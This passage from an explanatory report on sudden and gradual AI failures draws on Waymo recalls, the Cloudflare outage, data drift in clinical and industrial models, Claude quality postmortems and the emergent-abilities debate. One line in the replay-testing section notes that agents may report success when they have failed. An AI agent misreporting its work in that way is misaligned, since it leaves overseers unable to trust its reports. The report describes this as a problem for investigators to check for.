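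Suppose a model gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of an image with n input values is at distance σ√n, which is 5.54 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though the model gets 99 percent of those copies right. With only three input values, a typical noisy copy would be at distance 0.17, closer than the nearest error.

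The same formula shows how quickly innocent failures can increase when conditions get worse. If the nearest error stays at distance 0.23 and the noise falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the error rate drops from one copy in 100 to about two in a million. A tester who tried 10,000 noisy copies at this lower noise level would probably see no errors. If poor lighting later doubled the noise, about one copy in 100 would fail.

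Real networks have curved boundaries, but the formula predicted the distance to the nearest error well for most of the images that Ford and colleagues tested. It was least accurate for a network trained to resist attacks, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

The formula can fit a single image poorly. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted an error at distance 0.246, based on how often noise made the model label the image "miniature poodle". A search for that label found an error at 0.189, but a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024. The nearest error could be even closer, because the search could have missed it.

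Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a model gets a fraction μ of noisy copies wrong, and μ is less than half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible, and the five models they measured were already close to that limit. Developers could therefore move the errors much farther from noisy images only by reducing the error rate.

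Ford and colleagues argue from these results that adversarial examples and errors on noisy inputs have the same underlying cause. The curve-drawing experiment by Kindermans and Staats seems to be evidence against this, because ordinary errors clustered near the true dividing line, while pixel attacks succeeded on both easy and hard drawings.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different mistakes. Ford and colleagues started from errors on noisy images, but the ordinary errors Kindermans and Staats studied were on clean drawings. Kindermans and Staats also trained a network on drawings with added noise. Its accuracy under the pixel attack was 92.84 percent, compared with 12.86 percent for the network trained without noise, and its remaining errors were mostly on difficult drawings. This supports the link between noise and attacks. But the benefit shrank as the drawings got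 larger. At twice the resolution, an attack with the same strength per pixel reduced accuracy to 88.52 percent. Similar training had also helped less with the photographs Ford and colleagues used.

These results suggest that an inspector can partly predict failures on inputs that resemble the training data, because most of those failures will occur on difficult cases. When an input differs even slightly from the training data, as the part with the odd reflection did, a model may fail on it even though a person finds it easy. The evidence comes from tiny pixel changes to simple drawings, so it may not fully apply to reflections or road scenes.

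### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis offer an unusually detailed record of edge cases, because the company must file a public report with NHTSA for each safety recall. Waymo usually handles a recall by updating the cars' software or restricting where they drive, and seldom brings them into a workshop. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is right, the recalls concern rare failures in a system that does well on average.

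As the fleet has grown, so has the number of vehicles that share each fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which concerned collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, covered 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. Recalls in November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo taxis slowed or stopped for these buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. One was an existing feature that kept the taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. The other predicted what other road users would do, and a release dated 20 August changed how it did so. With the new predictions, the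 software sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved the taxi on.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers noticed an increased rate of these events and identified the cause in October. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Media reports had prompted NHTSA to open its own investigation on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

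This failure was sudden for anyone who judged the cars by their driving before September. Waymo could arguably have foreseen it, because a test that kept the new release waiting beside a stopped school bus might have revealed the problem. More data on what school buses look like would probably not have helped, since the cars had already begun to stop for them.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more violations in November that happened after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

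That cannot explain the incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, both of which the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining. In one of them, a remote worker wrongly told a car that the bus's signals were not active. The November update corrected how the software weighed blocking a bus against staying still, so it would not have prevented the worker's mistake.

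In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and notes that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

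The fix may still have prevented some incidents even though most came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the update, and almost a year then passed before the query. At a constant rate, about 85 percent of the incidents would have come after the update. Even if the update had prevented four out of five later incidents, slightly more than half of the remaining total would have come after it. School holidays and changes in the size of the fleet would alter these figures. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the public version of NHTSA's filing hides the total, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly.

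The January incidents show that cars could still pass stopped buses after the update. NHTSA now has to determine how many of the later cases came from the original fault.

### Floods, roadworks and police officers

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car instead of stopping it. The fault was in how the software responded to the water, so better detection alone would not have been enough. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles over this single event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In May it was still working on a permanent remedy.

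Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones has lasted longer. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the closure information its cars received and how they responded to it. On 18 May another seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

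Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. The cars were running the same software in similar conditions, so whatever caused one car's error was likely to cause the same error in others.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again after the May events. Between 16 and 29 June it updated the software in 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight and slowed a car that might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed from 25 June.

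Similar failures happened again in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In another case, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo withdrew freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes.

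Whether the June update failed depends on how broadly one defines the fault. Waymo filed the closed-lane incidents as a new defect, which is consistent with the update having fixed the situations it targeted but not similar ones. Similarly, when the developers of the Go program KataGo trained it against one form of attack, other forms still worked. But a car in a closed lane is equally dangerous to road workers whichever recall covers it.

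The car that tried to overtake the police had met a rolling roadblock, in which officers weave across the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such situations are hard to reduce to traffic rules. Human drivers who have never seen a rolling roadblock usually stay back because they can guess what the police want.

Waymo's other recall in November 2026 concerned intersections where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Officers directing traffic and blocked views are both common in cities, but the software failed to handle the two together. The recall also covered the whole fleet, and Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the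 recall.

### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, and uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. Every five minutes, it regenerates a file containing the model's features, which are the properties of a request that the model uses to make this estimate, and distributes the file across its network. On 18 November 2025, this file caused a worldwide outage, as the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained that day.

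Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries. The program that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features. The file normally contained about 60, but the duplicates raised the count above 200, and the program crashed when loading it. From about 11:20 UTC, many websites returned error pages.

Cloudflare was making the database change in stages, so at first some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others were bad. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They eventually stopped distributing new files and restored an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all systems had recovered by 17:06.

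Some customers used an older version of Cloudflare's software, which failed less visibly. Their websites stayed online, but the software failed to compute scores and gave every request a zero. Real scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (very probably human), so sites that blocked low scores could have turned away human visitors as well. The model had not become worse at its task in either version. Checking the file's size could have caught the problem before distribution, and Cloudflare afterwards planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

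In the Waymo cases, the clearest warning was often an earlier failure in a similar situation. Warnings before the first failure were harder to find or required a test that nobody had thought to run.

| Incident | Trigger | Warning available | Copies affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | A wait beside a stopped bus, after a change to the prediction software | None from earlier driving; a targeted test of the new release might have helped | 3,067 vehicles | Update complete after eight weeks; later violations under investigation |
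| Flooded road, April 2026 | Deep water on a 40 mph road | The software detected the water before the car reached it | 3,791 vehicles | Driving restrictions the same day; permanent remedy still in development in May |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Closed ramps and lanes | Closure signs and advance plans in Phoenix; the Phoenix events before those in California | 3,871 vehicles | Freeway restrictions, then an update in June |
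| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Lane closures in unusual circumstances | The construction-zone events in spring | 4,488 vehicles | No freeway trips; remedy still in development |
| Manual traffic control, 2026 | An officer hidden from view | None reported before the collision | 4,488 vehicles | Update complete on 6 November |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A feature file above a fixed limit | None from the model's accuracy; the file's size was measurable | Machines across the network | Most traffic back in about three hours |

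## How do AI systems degrade gradually?

The accuracy of the factory's classifier fell from 96 to 90 percent in a year, although nobody had changed its weights. It still gave the same answer for any given photograph, so either the factory was sending it different photographs or the correct answers had changed.

The error rate follows the earlier formula for the hazard, which multiplies the chance of each input, P(x), by the chance that the model fails on it. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and P(y | x) the chance that y is the correct answer. Then

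error rate = the sum, over all inputs x, of P(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

If f is fixed, the error rate can change only when P(x) changes, which is called input drift, or when P(y | x) changes, which is called concept drift. A deployed system can also get worse because its data sources or tools change, its developer retrains or updates the model, or errors accumulate in an agent's stored memory.

### Input drift and concept drift

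Suppose the factory makes steel and aluminium parts, and the classifier mislabels 2 percent of the steel parts and 12 percent of the aluminium ones. In January a fifth of the parts are aluminium, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4 percent. If the aluminium share rises by 5 percentage points a month, it reaches 80 percent after a year, and the overall error rate is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 10 percent, although the classifier's error rate on each metal has not changed. If the factory had moved towards steel instead, the drift would have improved the classifier's accuracy.

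As an example of concept drift, suppose the mix of parts stays the same and one photograph in ten shows a part with a dark stain. In January the stains are harmless, and the classifier correctly labels all these parts "sound". The supplier's alloy then slowly gets worse, and after a year 60 percent of the stained parts have a crack under the stain. The photographs look the same, so the classifier still labels these parts "sound". As a result, 6 percent of all labels have gone from right to wrong, which again brings the error rate to 10 percent.

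A technician could detect the shift to aluminium by comparing this month's photographs with last year's, without checking labels, but someone would have to cut parts open to discover the problem with the stains.

### How fast models age

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated thousands of deployments. They trained each model on a year of data, left it unchanged, and compared its error at a random later date with its error at the time of training. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and four standard methods, from linear regression to a neural network. Quality degraded in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of dataset and method, even though they had avoided datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity they were predicting.

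The decline was not always steady. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate. In other cases the typical error remained fairly low, but the gap between the best and worst predictions widened.

Vela and colleagues' results show that the same drift, even when it is too slight to stand out on a chart, can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, which seems too strong, because a frozen model's expected error cannot rise unless P(x) or P(y | x) changes.

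Evidence from systems in real use is more recent. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months while their models and alert thresholds stayed the same. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a system gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another was the calibration slope, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurred. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

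| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after six months or more | Calibration slope before deployment | Calibration slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of ward patients | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

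Taken alone, a slope of 0.71 means that patients with a predicted risk of 90 percent have an actual risk of about 83 percent, and those with a predicted risk of 10 percent have an actual risk of about 17 percent. In the first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01 in systems A, B and C, but their slopes had already fallen to between 0.86 and 0.93. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would therefore have noticed the problem late in these three systems. In system D, however, AUROC fell by 0.03 early on.

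Calibration declined mainly as inputs went missing or arrived late. In systems A and B, for example, recent vital signs and laboratory results were increasingly unavailable when the software computed a score. Changes in patient demographics were only weakly and inconsistently associated with the decline. These are correlations in four systems, so they don't establish the cause.

A useful warning system can also look miscalibrated, because staff treat the patients it flags and prevent the outcome it predicted. This is unlikely to explain much of the decline in system A, where the share of cases that led to intensive care stayed between 8.7 and 9.1 percent.

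Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found an even larger gap between the two kinds of measure. They trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 on its training data, but its forecasts of daily bed demand were off by an average of 7.4 beds, or about 12 percent of daily admissions.

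Such an error may not affect AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks the patients. If a model overstates every patient's chance of admission by a fifth, the ranking stays the same but the bed forecast is a fifth too high. Retraining the model every three or six months reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, although the error still grew over the six years.

A model's performance can also decline only slightly as it ages. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* describes models trained on single years of Hong Kong data and tested on patients from 2018. A model trained on data from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for one trained on data from 2017. However, AUROC can stay stable while calibration gets worse.

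### Language models and new facts

Language models face both kinds of drift. When an election changes who holds an office, the same question has a new correct answer, which is concept drift. Questions about events that happened after training are new inputs.

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) reports that language models' accuracy on questions generated from each day's news declined smoothly over time. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. In *TiEBe* (2025), accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around the end of the models' training data. The two patterns are compatible, because *TiEBe* groups events into periods of two or three years, and a smooth decline within the last period would look like a single drop.

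It is harder to know how much of the decline comes from outdated knowledge, because later questions may be more difficult. *NeoQA* (2025) acknowledges this possibility for a downward trend on weekly news quizzes. In *Test of Time* (2025), a language model reworded questions but left the answer options unchanged. GPT-4o-mini did 7.6 percentage points worse on events after its training data ended with the original wording, and 5.0 points worse with the new wording. GPT-4 went from 1.0 point worse to 2.8 points better. The size of the measured decline therefore depends heavily on question wording.

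### Updates, tools and memory

Retraining a model on newer data is a remedy, but it also turns some right answers into wrong ones. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, continued training six small open models on web pages newer than their original training data. For the model that gained most, answers to 25.3 percent of true-or-false questions about newer events changed from wrong to right and 13.1 percent changed from right to wrong, so its accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points.

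Some of these reversals were probably lucky or unlucky guesses, which are common on true-or-false questions. But on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is less likely to succeed, 11.8 percent still went from wrong to right and 6.0 percent from right to wrong. General abilities hardly changed, and average scores on 13 other tests stayed within 0.01 of their original level. A user who relied on one of the lost answers would still experience the update as a sudden failure.

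Companies that rent access to a model may not know when it has been updated. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can change a model's weights, safety policies or supporting software without changing the address that customers use. Customers' programs may then become less accurate, encounter new refusals or receive answers in a format they can't read. Published evaluations may also no longer describe the model in use, a problem that *Silent Updates* (2026) examines.

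*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 LLM APIs every hour for more than four months by recording the probabilities that each model assigned to a single token. It found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the APIs and none at the other 160. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with publicly available weights, where customers might expect more stability. A change in probabilities does not necessarily make the answers worse.

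A large change in a model's behaviour may not be a clear decline. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent case. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model name was the same.

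Changes in data sources and tools can cause errors even when the model works as before. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who then follows it. If an organisation regularly revises its procedures but doesn't update the assistant's library, such errors will become more common.

An agent's memory can go out of date in the same way. Suppose an agent stores facts about a business, and each fact has a 1 percent chance per week of becoming false. If nobody reviews the memory, about 41 percent of the facts from the first week will be wrong after a year. Errors can also multiply if the agent relies on false entries when it writes new ones.

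### Two declines in Claude's quality

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a diffuse decline in unusual detail. In early August, users began to complain that the company's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs in the software and hardware that ran the models.

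Starting on 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made this more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had much worse problems than others. About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

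Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally inserted unsuitable tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The other sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Anthropic exposed this second bug by removing a workaround that had hidden it. Whether the bug occurred depended on details such as how many requests the hardware processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

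Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because their results were too noisy. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on a test of 1,000 questions. Its score would typically vary by about 1.3 points between samples of questions by chance. A bug that affects 0.8 percent of requests can lower the score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than that variation.

Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the final answer to a test question could still be right. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

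A second decline followed in spring 2026, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
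- On 16 April, it told Claude to write shorter answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Staff often used different versions, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug. But a user outside Anthropic with enough records could detect a change. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and found that Claude was reasoning less and had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code first. Many of the symptoms she described matched Anthropic's explanation.

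Each of these faults began at a definite moment, so neither decline was steady like the wear of a valve. Overall quality appeared to decline gradually because the changes overlapped and affected different users at different times.

### What a gradual decline looks like

When degradation is gradual, errors are spread over time and become slightly more common across many inputs. If the factory takes 10,000 photographs a day, its classifier makes about 400 mistakes a day in January and 1,000 a day a year later. By contrast, the Waymo incidents in construction zones came in clusters.

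A steady decline also lets an operator predict when performance will cross a limit. Suppose staff check the labels on 10,000 photographs each month and find that accuracy has fallen by 1.5 points after three months. Two monthly results would typically differ by only about 0.3 points by chance. By extending the trend, staff can predict five months ahead that accuracy will reach the 92 percent limit in month eight. With only 1,000 photographs a month, the typical chance difference would be about 1 point, and the trend would be hard to see so early.

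The prediction assumes that the trend will continue, so it would have missed the breakdown of the neural network that had performed well for a year. Vela and colleagues also found yearly cycles in some models' errors, even for flight and hospital delays, where the original data had no obvious seasonal pattern. An operator who fitted a line to half a cycle could wrongly predict that the model would fail.

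### Abrupt drift and more frequent triggers

Drift can also happen overnight, for example if the factory replaces its camera or a customer halves the maximum scratch length it accepts. Accuracy would then drop in a single step, with no earlier trend to extrapolate. But if the customer announces the new limit a month ahead, the factory has time to retest the classifier, so the failure would not be sudden in the engineering sense.

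In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied an algorithm whose performance was stable in some periods and changed in others. The algorithm estimates the risk that a patient of the US Veterans Health Administration will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The researchers recalculated scores for each December from 2016 to 2020, using 27.8 million observations. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3 to 14.3 percent. The false positive rate rose, which corresponded to 18,288 more false alarms.

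They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, and they link the most pronounced changes to the COVID-19 pandemic. But the published figures imply that the largest drop, from about 18.4 to 15.7 percent, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, when the pandemic was just beginning to disrupt US hospitals, so the pandemic probably explains only part of the change.

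Overall accuracy was 89.9 percent at both the start and the end. In both years, the algorithm found about 48 percent of the patients who were hospitalised or died. These outcomes became rarer, falling from 3.8 to 3.0 percent of patients, but the researchers still counted a tenth of all patients as high-risk. That accounts for nearly all of the increase in the proportion of false alarms. Staff who used the high-risk list would have found fewer patients on it who needed help, but someone who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

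Slow drift can also make sudden failures more frequent. Suppose that as the sun gets lower in autumn, the share of photographs with the odd reflection doubles each week from one in 10,000. The factory's classifier would go from one confident mistake a day to 64 after six weeks, while its overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. Someone who counted reflections could predict that these mistakes would become more common.

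The error rate can increase much faster than the drift. In the earlier example, doubling the random noise raised the error rate from about two in a million to one in 100. A similar effect might explain why some of the models that Vela and colleagues tested worked well for a long time before deteriorating sharply.

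## How can one tell which kind of failure has occurred?

Suppose that in October, nine months after the factory installed its classifier, the classifier labels a cracked gear "sound", and the gear breaks the machine it is put into. The classifier's accuracy has been falling since January, so the gradual decline may have caused the mistake. But the classifier might have made the same mistake on its first day if shown the same photograph. Engineers can investigate by running old and new photographs through old and new versions of the classifier.

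### The replay test

The test has three checks:

- Run the photograph of the gear through the version that the factory first deployed, including its original settings and image-processing code.
- Run the original test set through the current system.
- Have people label a random sample of recent ordinary photographs, and compare the current system's accuracy on them with its accuracy on ordinary photographs from January.

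The program's accuracy in January was 96 percent. The engineers could get any of these results:

| January version's label for the gear | Accuracy now on the original test set | Accuracy now on recent ordinary photographs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sound" | 96% | 96% | A fault present since launch met a new kind of input |
| "Defective" | 91.5% | 91.5% | The system changed |
| "Sound" | 96% | 91.5% | The world changed |

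Suppose the engineers get the results in the bottom row. The world has changed, but this may not be why the program mislabelled the gear. If nobody has altered the program, and it always gives the same answer to the same photograph, the January version will repeat October's mistake. The engineers can therefore rule out an update as the cause, but not a fault the program already had in January.

To separate drift from an old fault, the engineers look at what the new errors have in common. Most are on aluminium parts, but the gear is steel and its photograph has an odd reflection. When they photograph it again without the reflection, the program labels it "defective". The gear's failure was therefore probably sudden, even though it happened during a gradual decline. They should also check earlier photographs for a steady rise in reflections, which would have been a warning.

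The January version's answer also has to be judged by the standard that applied in January. If a customer had halved the maximum scratch length in June, the old version would still pass a part whose scratch was between the new and old limits, but that answer would have been correct in January. A cracked gear was already defective in January, so passing it would have been an error then too.

The third check needs a large enough sample. A fall of 4.5 points is clear with 2,000 labelled photographs from each period, but with only 100 from each, chance alone would typically shift the difference by 3.4 points.

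The original test set doesn't have this problem, because both versions receive the same photographs. If the program has no randomness, even one changed answer means something in the system has changed. Engineers should compare the answers one by one, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average.

Changes to a system can cause either sudden failure or gradual degradation. Waymo's August 2025 release led to sudden failures beside school buses, whereas a series of small updates might gradually reduce accuracy over months. Running the same test set on each release would show whether accuracy fell in one step or many.

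### Random outputs, missing logs and withdrawn models

Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt one time in 20, both before and after an update. Engineers who replay the prompt 20 times on the old version have a 36 percent chance of seeing no failure, and could then wrongly blame the update. They need 59 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

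Turning off random word choice helps, but it doesn't make a model fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero wherever a model allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation in those models to causes such as rounding in hardware arithmetic and changes in server load.

An agent is harder to replay than a classifier because its behaviour also depends on its memory, its permissions and the responses of its tools. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that test reports state how complete the record of each run is. Even a complete record may not be enough, because if the replayed agent takes a different action from the original, the log contains no tool response to that action. Engineers therefore also need a working copy of the tools and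 data.

Investigators should check what the agent did, because it may report success when it has failed. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades agents on the records they leave in a database and ignores their closing message.

The old version may also no longer exist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash in June and July to help choose test questions. By the time of the main evaluation, Google had retired that model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so the evaluation left out 3.5 Flash. An operator who missed such a switch could replay an incident on the new model and believe it was the old one.

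Saved answers solve part of this problem. A company that kept the old model's answers to its test set can still compare them with the current system's answers. But it can't find out how the old model would have handled an input that first arrived in October.

### Is the suddenness real?

A gradual failure can look sudden if someone checks only the program's labels and not its scores, as with the fogging lens. Suppose that in January the program scores a cracked reference part 0.42 higher for "defective" than for "sound", and dust on the lens narrows this margin by 0.05 a month. The label is still correct in September and wrong in October, but a technician who recorded the scores could have predicted by spring when it would change.

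Averages can have the opposite effect and make many abrupt changes look smooth. Let m(x) be the amount of dust that would make the program mislabel photograph x, and d(t) the amount on the lens at time t. Then

accuracy at time t = the share of photographs with m(x) > d(t)

Each photograph's label flips at a single moment. If the values of m(x) are spread out, the flips happen at different times and accuracy falls smoothly. If most photographs have nearly the same value, their labels flip together and accuracy drops suddenly, even though the dust builds up at a constant rate.

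All-or-nothing scoring can also turn a small change into a large drop. Suppose an agent must get 1,000 steps right to complete a task, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent can't correct its mistakes. Its chance of completing the task is then p^1,000. At 99.99 percent success per step, it completes 90 percent of tasks. At 99.9 percent it completes 37 percent, and at 99 percent only about one in 23,000. Over the same range, the share of correct steps falls by less than one percentage point.

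### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about improvements in language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Scores on some tasks stayed near zero or near chance as models grew, then rose sharply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric had created many of these jumps. Let p be a model's chance of getting one token right, and suppose p rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

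accuracy ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − p)

Suppose a model must get all five tokens of an answer right, and its errors are independent. As its chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its accuracy on the whole answer rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted the edits needed to correct each answer instead of requiring an exact match. Even with exact matching, testing on more questions showed that the smaller models were above chance and that accuracy improved smoothly.

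Schaeffer and colleagues also found that two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those metrics. They did not claim that real emergent abilities are impossible.

Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often need exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. He also gave examples in which performance still changed sharply under metrics that award partial credit.

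Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On four of 12 datasets, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On the two multiple-choice datasets they examined further, the threshold also appeared in a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the correct option. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so this is good evidence that improvement can start at a definite point, but not that the ability arrives all at once.

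More recent work suggests that the choice of metric explains only some of the jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that sharp transitions also occur in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. It does not settle which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

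### Applying the argument to failures

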